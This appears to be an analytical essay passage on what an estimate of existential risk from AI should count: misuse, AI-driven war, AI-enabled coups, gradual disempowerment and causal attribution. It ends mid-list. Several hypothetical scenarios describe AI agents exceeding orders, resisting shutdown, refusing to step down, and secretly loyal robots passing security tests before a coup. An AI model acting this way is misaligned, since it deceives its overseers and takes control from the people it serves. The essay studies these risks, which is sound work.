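The Existential Risk Observatory criticised the report in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, objecting that a superintelligent AI need not limit itself to three methods that humans had thought of. It also argued that an AI could take control without killing most people. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, about 1,150 people died and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. Once an AI, or a group of people led by one, had the same kind of control over the world, it could cause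 extinction by any method it chose.

This is a good objection to treating RAND's results as an upper limit on AI risk. It is less helpful for estimating misuse, because the example is about conquest, and a group that conquers the world usually wants living subjects. RAND's point about isolated survivors still applies to someone who wants everyone dead. Including misuse should therefore raise a doom figure limited to extinction less than one that also covers permanent collapse. This is part of the reason that, in the earlier estimates, human misuse added half a percentage point for one group of forecasters and 8 points for one blogger.

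### Does it matter who decides?

Nielsen makes the most general case for counting misuse. He argues that the danger lies in the power that AI gives, "whether that power is then wielded by humans or by out-of-control machines". A deep understanding of nature can be used for good or harm, as quantum mechanics led to modern materials and semiconductors but also to nuclear weapons. A superintelligence that greatly speeds up science would find cures, but might also find what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could end humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the possibility that such technologies exist the Vulnerable World Hypothesis.

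On this view, misaligned takeover is a special case of a larger problem, and a figure that covers only takeover leaves out most of what should worry people. Nielsen thinks the focus on takeover has had two bad effects. Some people find it implausible that machines would go rogue, so they dismiss the whole risk. Others accept the risk but work only on alignment, which makes AI more useful and profitable and so brings dangerous knowledge sooner.

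The 2023 follow-up by Rosenberg and colleagues gives some support to the first claim. They looked for events before 2030 that would change the participants' minds. The most informative questions for the concerned group tended to be about alignment, while those for the sceptics tended to be about lethal technologies and about AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. So at least some sceptics would take the risk more seriously if they saw new weapons, whoever controlled them.

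Nielsen's argument supports a figure for dangerous technology more directly than a figure for AI. He considers the objection that the real worry is scientific ingenuity used for destruction, not superintelligence, and he agrees with it. If ordinary scientists could eventually find the same destructive recipe, AI changes when it appears and how many people can use it. Those changes could still determine whether humanity survives, since a slower discovery would leave time to prepare a defence.

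AI takeover differs from the risk of dangerous knowledge because it might not require any new invention. If AI systems already ran much of the infrastructure and controlled millions of robots, they could turn against people and cut off food and power. A world that had banned every dangerous technology might still be vulnerable to this, so the two risks need separate estimates even if both belong in the total.

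A doom figure is a prediction, which is a reason to count misuse if AI makes a catastrophe more likely. If AI raises the yearly risk of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, someone deciding how much to worry about AI would want to know about the extra 1.2 points. The case against counting misuse is that a human chose to do it. When a person kills with a tool that worked as intended, the natural explanation is the person's motive, and people don't usually list murders by poison as deaths caused by chemistry. This is a reasonable way to assign blame, but it doesn't change how much AI adds to the risk.

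A more practical objection to counting misuse is that it needs different remedies. Better alignment would not stop an extremist with an obedient model, and screening orders for genetic material would not stop an AI from deceiving its makers. Yet experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study expected a combination of safeguards on AI models and screening of orders to work well. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better monitoring of pandemics, all of which would help whether the attacker was a human or an AI. The differences in remedies are a good reason to give misuse its own number, but not to leave it out of the total. Nielsen would add that leaving it out hides the need for any remedy besides alignment.

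The third objection, which is partly right, is that some attacks would happen without AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) describes AI as making existing risks worse, including cyberattacks and the spread of biological and nuclear weapons. A figure for AI should not include the 0.3% that experts expected before they assumed any new abilities, except for whatever AI already contributed to it. Counting every future bioterrorist attack in which the attacker consulted a chatbot will overstate the risk from AI.

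The case for including misuse in a broad figure is strong, provided the figure covers only catastrophes that AI makes possible or more likely. A narrow figure is still the right one for someone who wants to know how likely AI systems are to turn against humanity, but it shouldn't be called the whole risk from AI.

### When the AI goes further than its user asked

The line between misuse and takeover is hardest to draw when a malicious person gives an AI agent an order and the agent exceeds it. Suppose an extremist group tells an agent to shut down one country's power grid for a week. That order could lead to catastrophe in several ways.

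| What happens | Would it have happened with an obedient agent? | Would it have happened without the group? | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does as told, and the blackout leads to a nuclear war | Yes | No | Misuse, then war |
| The agent shuts down grids everywhere so that no neighbour can help, and stops when told, but too late | No | No | Misuse and accident |
| The agent does the same, resists the group's attempts to stop it, and takes control | No | No | Misuse and takeover |
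| The agent was already looking for a chance to seize power, and the group gave it access | No | Probably, but later | Takeover |

In the third case, the catastrophe requires both the group's malice and the agent's disobedience. A narrow figure should include it, because AI ends up in control against everyone's wishes, including the extremists'. It also belongs in an estimate of misuse, since the agent might have stayed harmless with a peaceful user. A broad figure should count it only once.

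The second case differs from the third in whether the agent accepts correction, not in how much damage it does. An agent that destroys civilisation because it misunderstood an order hasn't taken power. Someone whose narrow figure covers every failure of alignment would include this case too, while someone who counts only takeovers would not. The word "misaligned" isn't enough to decide which of them is right.

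RAND's analysis suggests that misuse may often turn into something like the third case if it goes as far as extinction. After most people had died, someone would still have to find and kill the survivors. The extremists might be dead by then, and an AI that finished their plan would be following its last instructions, but no living person would control it. Calling this purely a human act would be misleading, although a human had chosen the goal.

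These cases go well beyond what AI has done so far. Axios reports that the International AI Safety Report judged today's systems unable to cause humanity to lose control, but adds that some agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously. Agents would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown before one that exceeded its orders could cause a global catastrophe.

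### How AI could lead to war

AI could make war more likely even if nobody uses it in a weapon. *AI National Security Scenarios* lists "global conflict and war due to accelerating competition between AI superpowers" separately from malicious use and rogue superintelligence. A state that expects to fall behind has a reason to fight early. Suppose it thinks it has a 50% chance of winning a war today, but only a 10% chance in three years, when its rival will have much better AI. It might attack now even if the two states have no other quarrel worth a war. The rival could promise never to use its advantage, but nothing would force it to keep the promise once it was stronger.

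AI could lead to war through fear alone, even if the feared system never existed. For example, a state could bomb its rival's data centres to prevent a breakthrough that was never going to come.

AI could also leave people less time to think. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen recalls that Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov each made a personal decision that stopped a full-scale nuclear exchange. If an AI system had held their jobs, or had given their superiors only a few minutes to decide, people might have had no chance to hesitate. Nielsen's earlier talk mentions the 2010 stock market crash, in which trading algorithms helped wipe out more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes. A stock exchange can suspend trading after a mistake, but governments have no equivalent once a missile has hit a city.

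The third mechanism is a threat to nuclear deterrence, such as AI that can find the submarines a state relies on to strike back. False information could have a similar effect. RAND's researchers distinguish between "soft" disinformation, such as messages persuading leaders that an enemy is about to attack, and "hard" disinformation, such as manipulated technical data that seem to show incoming missiles. They also consider governments deliberately giving AI a role in nuclear decisions, and AI gaining unauthorised access to the weapons.

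The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) warned that opportunities to build AI into nuclear command systems were growing while the barriers were falling. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) includes nuclear stability and military decisions among the areas where AI is changing global risks. But automation in nuclear command is older than modern AI. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch a nuclear counterstrike if its leaders had been killed.

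All of these mechanisms are plausible, but there is no estimate of their size comparable to the pandemic study's. Nobody has a record of similar crises with and without advanced AI. In some crises AI might help, for example by recognising a false alarm that a tired officer would have believed. A person who adds war to a doom figure is therefore relying mostly on judgement.

If RAND is right that a nuclear war would leave survivors, counting AI-fuelled nuclear war should hardly change a figure for immediate extinction. It could change a figure for existential catastrophe much more, because the survivors might never rebuild. RAND's researchers also warn that a small, weakened population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster, so extinction could follow much later.

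### How war could lead to an AI catastrophe

War can also make an AI catastrophe more likely. A government that is losing has strong reasons to deploy an AI system before its engineers have finished testing it, and to give it control over weapons. Researchers in enemy countries would stop sharing information with each other about dangerous AI behaviour. Nielsen expects armed forces and intelligence agencies to build versions of AI with far fewer restrictions than the public ones, and war would give those organisations more money and less scrutiny.

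In the 2023 project, Rosenberg and colleagues asked how a war between major powers by 2030 would affect the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group's median estimate was 40% if such a war happened and about 19% if it didn't.

The effect on their overall estimate is much smaller, because they didn't think such a war was likely to happen so soon. Their overall median at the end of the project was 20%. If one person held all three views, that person would be giving the war a chance of about 5%:

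0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 19% ≈ 20%

Ruling out a major war before 2030 would then lower the total by only about one percentage point. This estimate is rough because it combines group medians. It also excludes wars after 2030, which could matter more if AI were stronger by then.

War also may not account for the whole difference between 40% and 19%. Forecasters would learn from news of a major war that governments cooperated badly, and AI might be more dangerous in such a world even without the fighting. Some forecasters may also have been thinking of a war that itself became an existential catastrophe because of new AI weapons, which the project's definition of "AI causes" allowed for.

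### Which wars belong in the figure?

If war leads a government to release an unsafe system and that system takes over, a narrow figure already includes the outcome, because it is a misaligned takeover even though a human decision to fight led to it. Someone who says "I don't count war" probably doesn't mean to exclude this case, and their number would be too low if they did.

The dispute is about wars in which humans use weapons to destroy civilisation and AI never takes control. Nielsen's argument applies to some of these wars, because AI might give states much worse weapons than they have now. He says race dynamics explain why anyone would build them. States want threats so terrible that nobody dares to attack, and they can end up able to destroy the world without ever wanting to.

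It applies less well when the weapons are old. If two states fight with nuclear missiles designed decades ago because one feared the other's AI, the AI provided a motive but no destructive power. A broad figure could reasonably still include such a war, since it might not have happened without advanced AI. But states have fought over territory, trade and fear of a rising rival for centuries, and these two might have found another reason.

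The objection that humans make the decision is also weaker for some wars than others. The decision is clearly human when a president orders an attack after months of planning. But if an AI system reports incoming missiles and the president has four minutes to respond, almost everything the president believes about the situation comes from the AI, even though the president still decides. If the report was false, it would be odd to exclude the resulting war from a figure for AI risk only because a human gave the order.

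Some measures against war, such as arms control treaties and direct lines between leaders, would help even if AI made no further progress. Others, such as keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches, are specific to AI. Measures of the first kind reduce the risk of war in general, so their existence doesn't show that AI is harmless.

A workable rule for a broad figure is to include a war if AI was needed either to start it or to make it an existential catastrophe. This covers the false alarm and the new superweapon, and it leaves out a nuclear war that would have started and been just as deadly without AI. The rule is harder to apply to a war over a rival's expected lead, because a forecaster must guess whether the two states would otherwise have stayed at peace. Counting every war in which armies use AI would be easier, but that would soon include nearly every war as AI becomes normal military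 equipment.

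## Should power concentration and gradual disempowerment count?

Unlike a terrorist attack or a war, power concentration and gradual disempowerment may involve no immediate deaths and no particular day on which the catastrophe happened. The AI may even do just what its owners ask. Someone who pictures doom as machines killing everyone will leave both routes out, but someone who pictures it as humanity losing its future may think they are the most likely routes.

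The phrase "loss of control" leaves open whether power concentration and gradual disempowerment count. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes three mechanisms of disempowerment that Bales distinguished in 2024. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over humans. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get desirable things, and in disenfranchisement, they play the key role in determining humanity's future. Only domination sounds much like a takeover. People could live well under AI administrators and be disenfranchised without being dominated. If a dictator rules through obedient AI police, the person dominating the population is a human, not an AI system.

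### How AI could make a coup easier

The main way AI could concentrate power is by replacing the soldiers and officials whose help a coup needs, any of whom might otherwise refuse, warn others or change sides. In their 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, the subject of AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain this mechanism and describe three ways it could happen.

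- Singular loyalty: a head of state or military leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. This can happen openly, since leaders can present it as an ordinary chain of command.
- Secret loyalty: the head of an AI project builds systems that seem to serve their users but really serve the project's head. Military robots could pass their security tests, then carry out a coup once the armed forces have deployed them.
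- Exclusive access: a few people in a company or government have AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons, and use it to gain power until they can take over.

Secret loyalty is hard to classify under a narrow figure. The robots hide their real goal during testing, like the misaligned system in the usual takeover story, and nearly everyone who worked on them would be horrified by what they do. But one of their makers intended that goal. The case looks like misaligned takeover if "goals their makers did not intend" refers to the company as a whole, but if it refers to the person who secretly chose the goal, the AI is aligned with its maker.

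Power could also become concentrated without a coup. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that a company or country could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance by filing patents on an unprecedented scale, or by shaping regulation while it still has the influence. They also point out that a cyberattacker may gain control of an enemy's forces, not just disable them. In the extreme case, almost all global power could end up with one country, one company or even one person.

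Amodei, who runs one of the companies that people worry about, accepts part of this argument. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports him conceding that AI tends to concentrate power, because models improve as their developers put more resources into them. He thinks publishing a model's weights helps somewhat but mostly shifts power to whoever has the most chips. He also thinks institutions such as courts can spread power out again, so he doesn't consider this concentration inevitable.

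### When would a dictatorship be permanent enough?

A coup isn't an existential catastrophe in itself, since dictatorships usually end. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats people as permanently disempowered when they lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and permanently lack any realistic means of regaining it. It rates influence from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence), and separately rates how likely the loss is to be permanent. An occupied country with powerful allies would score low on influence, but its loss would be rated unlikely to be permanent.

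AI could weaken many of the things that end dictatorships, though each leaves the ruler some danger.

| What can end a dictatorship | How AI could prevent it | What might still end it |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers refuse to fire | Automated forces replace them | A rival gains control of the forces |
| Citizens strike or revolt | Surveillance finds the organisers, and AI does the strikers' work | The surveillance misses a plot inside the ruling group |
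| The ruler dies | AI continues to enforce the ruler's instructions | Heirs disagree about what the instructions mean |
| Another state defeats it | The regime controls every other state, or can deter them all | A rival develops AI that is just as strong |

The last row is the hardest for a would-be permanent ruler to satisfy. A dictatorship in one country, however stable, leaves most of humanity free to shape the future. It would count toward a doom figure only if it ruled the world, or if several such regimes divided the world between them, with no realistic prospect of change.

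Some people expect AI to make this possible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, on AI's potential to create "infinitely stable dictatorships", and predicts that the concentration of power through AI infrastructure will be nearly impossible to reverse. But that prediction covers a handful of dominant corporations as well as states, and a government can break up a company that no competitor can beat. The prediction also leaves some chance of reversal, and over thousands of years a regime could make a mistake that ends it.

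Another doubt is whether permanent control by a few people would destroy most of the future's value. One participant in the online debate over these risks argues that humanity's potential might still be realised, with most people shut out of it. That would be a monstrous injustice, but on this view not an existential catastrophe. The answer depends on how the rulers use their unchecked power, since keeping everyone in misery would destroy most of what the future could hold, but it is not obvious that letting billions of people live freely and well would do so.

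So only part of the risk of a coup belongs in a doom figure. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a 2025 interview with Davidson, gives a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years. If one in five such coups led to permanent and ruinous rule over the world, coups would add 2 percentage points to the doom figure. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of that fraction, although it affects the result as much as the 10% does.

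### How people could lose influence without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems can't work without human labour and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always held. They argue that AI could end this dependence on people, and that voting and buying would then lose much of their force as well.

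Labour has received around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People have money because someone finds their work worth paying for, and their spending gives businesses a reason to supply what they want. If AI does nearly all work better and more cheaply, most people stop earning wages and have less say over what the economy produces. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes it harder to keep humans in those jobs. In one simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and collapse only as automation nears completion, so early wage growth would be poor evidence against a later collapse.

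States need citizens to pay taxes, run the administration and serve in the army. Governments that live off oil need their citizens less, so they can buy the loyalty of a small elite and pay less attention to everyone else. Taxes on AI companies could have the same effect. Automated police would not refuse to fire on a crowd, and might prevent the crowd from gathering. Elections could continue while politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says.

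Culture has so far needed human minds to spread. Beliefs that ruined the communities that held them tended to disappear with those communities, which roughly limited how harmful a successful idea could be. That limit no longer holds, because AI systems can produce ideas and pass them to one another. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Journalists and users wrote about it, their articles became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. The harm was small, but the personality survived partly because machines reproduce it easily.

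Losing influence over one of the three systems makes it harder for people to use the others to protect themselves. If the state taxed AI profits and gave everyone an income, for example, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They might demand more direct democracy to keep it in check, but that would make it easier for anyone who could shape public opinion with AI to capture the state. Meanwhile, companies that gain from automation can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising for more of it.

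In the milder of two endings that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of resources, until nearly all economic activity serves purposes that mean nothing to them. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and food becomes unaffordable while entertainment is almost free.

The process could start well before AI works on its own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that humans will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win business but produce work that fits human values less well, important parts of the economy and culture could drift away from those values even with a person in every team.

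This argument explains well why institutions might come to treat most people worse, but it is less convincing about why everyone would permanently lose power. The oil states support only the first claim, since their rulers have plenty of power.

### Related accounts of a slow catastrophe

Critch starts from industries rather than institutions, and divides them into a machine economy and a human economy. The machine economy includes mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight, and contains everything needed to build and maintain more machines. The human economy consists of healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. In earlier work with Stuart Russell, which Kulveit and colleagues quote, he describes how companies automate to work faster, then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those deals are faster too. Eventually they form a "production web" that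 doesn't need people as workers or customers. The companies in it have no reason to protect people, who die of pollution, a lack of resources or armed conflict.

Critch also thinks some people will want this, or at least accept it. He expects 1% to 10% of humanity to tolerate the change and gain power by doing so, until machines replace them too. Some care only about short-term profit, and others regard AI as a worthy successor to our species. Obedient AI wouldn't prevent this outcome, because it would obey these people. He could therefore give a 50% probability to extinction by this route, on top of the risk of losing control of an early system.

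However, disempowerment would have to go very far to cause extinction. A critic of Kulveit and colleagues estimates that feeding everyone costs about 1% of world GDP, and that this share falls as the economy grows. Another participant in the discussion replied that living as comfortably as today would take roughly all of today's GDP. But if AI made the economy a hundred times larger, that would be only 1% of the new total. For everyone to die, people would have to lose control of almost all spending, or the automated industries would have to make the planet uninhabitable despite people's objections.

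The first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a gradual failure. Machine learning is good at achieving whatever people can measure, so society gets more of that and less of what it wants. For example, a system might reduce reported crime without reducing crime. As AI takes over more decisions, people lose the ability to notice the difference and correct it. This failure requires systems with the wrong goals, but they don't have to plot against anyone. Kulveit and colleagues summarise the post as an argument that sudden disempowerment is unlikely. That summary fits the first part better than the second, in which AI systems seek influence and "cause sudden breakdowns", a phrase they also quote.

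Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives the broadest version. Her decisive hypothesis covers abrupt, large-scale events that end humanity or permanently reduce its potential. Under her accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and job losses, could weaken society until a triggering event, possibly a modest one, causes an irreversible collapse.

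Kasirzadeh quotes Ord as saying that by catastrophe he means "a single decisive event", not a combination of events that is bad in sum. Taken literally, this definition would exclude the slow routes. But a slow process can still have a decisive moment. If people could reverse their loss of influence in 2050 but not in 2060, the loss became irreversible at some point in between, even if nobody noticed.

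| Account | What changes gradually | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions stop needing people | People lose all influence, and perhaps the means to live |
| Critch | Industries serve machines instead of people | Extinction |
| Christiano, first part | Society pursues what it can measure | People can no longer steer |
| Kasirzadeh | Smaller harms weaken society | A trigger causes permanent collapse |

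Someone who adds "gradual" risks to a doom figure could mean any of several scenarios. Kasirzadeh's version ends with a visible disaster, while the economy keeps growing in the milder version from Kulveit and colleagues.

### Would aligned AI prevent the slow loss?

Davidson doesn't consider gradual disempowerment a separate major risk. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, he argues that the most convincing versions of the scenario either rely on misaligned AI or leave a small group of humans in charge. The first kind would count as misalignment and the second as power concentration.

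In Davidson's view, people will stop earning wages, but some will still own companies, land and computers, and AI can invest for them. If AI systems were paid wages, governments could tax those wages at over 50% and give the money to humans. Owners would also decide which culture to pay for. A few dozen people control the leading governments and AI companies, and he finds it hard to see how they would lose power if they had truthful, superintelligent advisers to warn them.

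Davidson accepts that ordinary citizens could lose their influence to a small elite, and that markets could cause this without anyone plotting a coup. His argument therefore moves much of the danger from gradual disempowerment to power concentration. Anyone persuaded by it should lower their estimate for the first route, but may need to raise it for the second.

Kulveit and colleagues answer the general objection in their paper by arguing that the drift can happen even if each AI system successfully follows the goals it was given. A company's AI raises profits, a ministry's AI makes the ministry efficient, and a voter's AI finds the voter something enjoyable to watch, but none of them has the job of keeping humanity in charge.

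A co-author added online that institutions will have AI systems loyal to the institution, not to the people who nominally run it. Britain's tax authority, for instance, still collects money in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how to spend it. A critic answered that Parliament fought a civil war against one king and beheaded him, and that later kings gave up power partly to avoid the same fate. If AI gained power like that, it would look much more like an ordinary takeover than a gradual drift.

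The economic history is more favourable to Kulveit and colleagues. They cite Millidge's example of England's landed aristocracy, who owned most of the country's wealth before the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. A group that owns most of the wealth when rapid growth begins may therefore not keep it. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, so the example doesn't show that humans as a whole would lose it to AI.

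Much of the disagreement is about whether keeping humans in control reduces a group's resources once or slows its growth permanently. Suppose two groups start with equal resources, and only one insists on human control. If that group loses half of its resources at the start, and both then grow at the same rate, it keeps a third of the total forever. If it instead loses nothing at the start but grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 20%, its share falls to about 15% after 20 years and about 1% after 50. Davidson's side expects something like the first case, since an aligned AI can run a business as competitively as any other AI and hand the profits to its owner. The other side expects the second, because checking and understanding what AI does takes time every day.

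People may also not want good advice. If a user doesn't want to hear that a comfortable arrangement will end badly in 30 years, an AI that respects the user's wishes might not say so. Davidson tries to build the best case for the paper along these lines. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, selling systems that flatter their users and play down long-term risks. People come to believe that AI deserves resources of its own, and those who disagree use AI less and fall behind. He found this argument more convincing than he had expected.

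Part of the dispute is about what "aligned" means. A slow loss of everything people value is misalignment by definition if the word means that AI serves humanity's interests overall, but it can happen with aligned AI if the word means that each system does what its developer or owner wants. The second meaning is more useful for a doom figure, because people who give narrow figures usually have in mind systems that act against their developers' wishes. They have not counted a world where every system obeys and humanity still loses its influence, which therefore needs its own entry. Cases in which AI systems actively seek power can stay under takeover, and cases in which a few people keep power can go under power concentration.

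Handing over decisions isn't always a loss, either. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake not to let aligned AI make many decisions, because humans are often selfish and incompetent. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice still has influence if they can change doctors. A handover should count only if people can't reverse it and it leads somewhere they would not have chosen.

### Would people let it happen?

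A slow catastrophe gives people time to react. Davidson points out that they would understand the problem much better once it began, could use AI to help solve it, and would have enormous incentives to do so if everyone was losing power. He therefore thinks much of the work on it can wait, unlike work on takeovers and coups, where the danger may become obvious only when it is too late.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for scenarios in which feedback only makes things worse and society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička thinks this gives technology too much power over events. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door, but people decide whether to walk through it. People also react to what they expect, not only to what has happened. For example, customers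 who fear that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

This is a good criticism of any account that presents gradual disempowerment as inevitable. It is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who say that intervention is still possible. They also discuss protest at some length and explain why it might stop working once a state has automated its police and no longer needs its citizens' labour. Resistance has a much better chance while companies still need workers than it would 20 years later.

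Resistance also might not make the future safer. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives. Such conflict might stop the slow loss of influence, but it could also start a war or give a government an excuse to seize emergency powers. The probability would then move from gradual disempowerment to other routes that a broad figure includes.

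Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, calls gradual disempowerment a major part of the problem even in worlds that would have survived the other threats. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he says he knows of no good proposed solution.

Few people have given this route a number since 2025. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power, with technical alignment solved, is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Someone who gave 10% to those dangers would therefore add about 1% for a purely gradual route. Critch's estimate is far higher, at 50%. Both men are considering a world where AI obeys, so scope doesn't fully explain the difference. Critch expects competition and willing collaborators to defeat any attempt to keep humans in charge, while Davidson expects a small number of powerful people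 to protect their own interests.

### A junta that stops deciding

Suppose six generals have exclusive access to their country's strongest AI and a drone army that obeys only them. They seize power, and within five years they have disabled every other state's weapons and rule the world. At first they make all the important decisions. Then they let the AI set budgets, appoint judges and police the provinces, because it does these jobs better and reading its reports takes all day. Thirty years later, the only surviving general approves all the AI's decisions without reading them.

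| What happens next | Can the general still take back control? | Routes that could claim the result |
|---|---|---|
| The general is content, and the AI keeps the regime going by the junta's rules forever | Yes, but never tries | Power concentration |
| The general wants to change course, but nobody can run the food supply without the AI, and nobody understands it well enough to alter it | No, although the AI never disobeyed | Power concentration and gradual disempowerment |
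| The general orders the AI to step down and it refuses, because it had wanted power from the start | No | Power concentration and misaligned takeover |
| The general orders free elections, and the AI organises them | Yes | None, because the dictatorship was temporary |

In the second case, "gradual disempowerment" is an accurate but slightly odd label, because almost everyone on Earth lost their influence on the day of the coup or soon after. The slow handover took influence from only six more people. Those six still mattered, because as long as they could change their minds, the regime could end as it does in the fourth case.

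The third case is harder to assign. If the AI planned the coup and used the generals as a front, the generals never really ruled, and a narrow figure should include the case. If the AI only became able to disobey decades later, the coup was one disaster and the AI's disobedience was a second. A coup could also make the second disaster more likely, because plotters who use AI instead of human helpers have few people to check what it is doing.

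Suppose there are 100 such coups, of which 40 end like the first case, 25 like the second, 15 like the third and 20 like the fourth. A narrow figure would include 15 catastrophes, and a broad one 80, provided the permanent regimes were bad enough to qualify. Adding separate totals for power concentration (80), gradual disempowerment (25) and misaligned takeover (15) would give 120, because the overlapping cases would be counted twice.

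## When AI is one cause among several, how much of the catastrophe is due to AI?

Suppose that in 2034 two great powers come close to war. They close their borders, stop sharing medical data and accuse each other of planning an attack. An extremist group then releases a virus. The group had been about to give up after a year of failed experiments when an AI model found its mistake. Health agencies would have contained the outbreak in a calmer year, but each government blames the other and hides what it knows, so the disease spreads and civilisation never recovers.

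There are four tests that someone might use to decide whether AI caused this.

- Any involvement: AI played some part.
- But-for cause: the catastrophe would not have happened without AI.
- Proximate cause: the last decisive act before the harm was the AI's.
- Raised probability: AI made the catastrophe more likely than it would otherwise have been.

The pandemic passes every test except proximate cause, because a person released the virus. Small changes to the story give different answers.

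| Version of the story | Any involvement | But-for | Proximate | Raised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As told above | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The model only translated a manual, which the group could have done without it | Yes | No | No | Hardly |
| Another group, without AI, released an equally deadly virus on the same day | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A misaligned AI planned everything and tricked a courier into opening the vial | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
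| The model usually gives good advice, but this time it was wrong and the group succeeded by ignoring it | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Counting every catastrophe that involves AI in any way includes too much, as the example of the translated manual shows. Once every laboratory, army and ministry uses AI, nearly every catastrophe will involve it. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) describes the same problem in epidemiology. A researcher who treated being over 15 as a risk factor for breast cancer could attribute 100% of cases to it, but would learn nothing about the disease.

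The but-for test excludes the translated manual but still counts some very remote causes. Greaves imagines helping someone across the road, which happens to affect who is born later and so leads to a permanent dictatorship a century afterwards. The dictatorship would not have happened but for that help. One solution Greaves considers is that an event "brings about" a catastrophe only if the causal chain is predictable or would survive small changes in circumstances. Under this rule, a dating app whose algorithm introduced the virus-maker's parents would not count, but a model that corrected the experiment would.

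The same test also misses some causes. If two groups release equally deadly viruses on the same day, and either virus alone would destroy civilisation, neither is a but-for cause of the collapse, even though together they caused it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. J. L. Mackie's definition of a cause, quoted in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, avoids the problem. It allows a cause to be an "insufficient but necessary part" of a set of conditions that was enough to produce the result, even if another set would also have been enough. The AI model was a necessary part of the first group's set, so it was a cause.

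Most people would find the case easier if the second group had planned its attack for six months later. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) gives the example of a First World War soldier who is killed by a machine gun ten seconds before a shell explodes in his trench. The bullet killed him, even if he would have died ten seconds later without it.

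Proximate cause matches how people often talk about causes. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, observe that people think of the switch as what turns on a light because it is usually the last thing to act, and notice the wiring and the bulb only when one of them fails. In the pandemic, releasing the virus was like pressing the switch, and the AI's help was part of the wiring. Lawyers use "proximate" for causes with a more direct connection to the harm or more responsibility for it. That makes sense in court, but a test based on the last act would exclude the case of the misaligned AI and the courier, because a human performed that act. This is a very odd result, since almost everyone who gives a narrow doom figure would include that case. The test can also count cases where AI made little difference. If the extremists had released their virus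 from a drone with an AI autopilot, AI would have performed the last act, though a simple timer might have done just as well.

Raised probability is best suited to forecasts, since a forecaster doesn't know what will happen. It is less suited to explaining a particular event. In the last row of the table, access to the model made the group more likely to succeed, but the model contributed nothing to the group's success.

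A forecaster also has to separate AI's effect on the risk from what they learn about the risk from news about AI. Ord makes this distinction for climate change. Cuts in emissions lowered the risk, while evidence that the climate is less sensitive than feared showed that the risk had been lower all along. Similarly, if a government suddenly used AI to screen every purchase of laboratory equipment, a forecaster might raise their estimate of bioterrorism because they suspected the government knew of a plot, even though the AI would not have made an attack more likely.

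### From yes or no to a share

Epidemiologists measure how much of a disease is due to a cause such as smoking with the attributable fraction:

attributable fraction = (P1 − P0) / P1

If the risk of catastrophe is 5% with AI and 2% without it, AI adds 3 percentage points, which is 60% of the total risk. Only the 3 points can be compared with other doom figures, because the 60% would be the same if the two risks were 0.05% and 0.02%.

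It is tempting to read the 60% as the share of catastrophes in which AI played a causal part. Greenland and Robins show why that can be wrong with an invented group of soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Over 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, 6 more than would have done without the radiation. The attributable fraction is therefore 6/24, or 25%. But two very different stories fit these numbers:

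- The radiation caused 6 cases and had nothing to do with the other 18.
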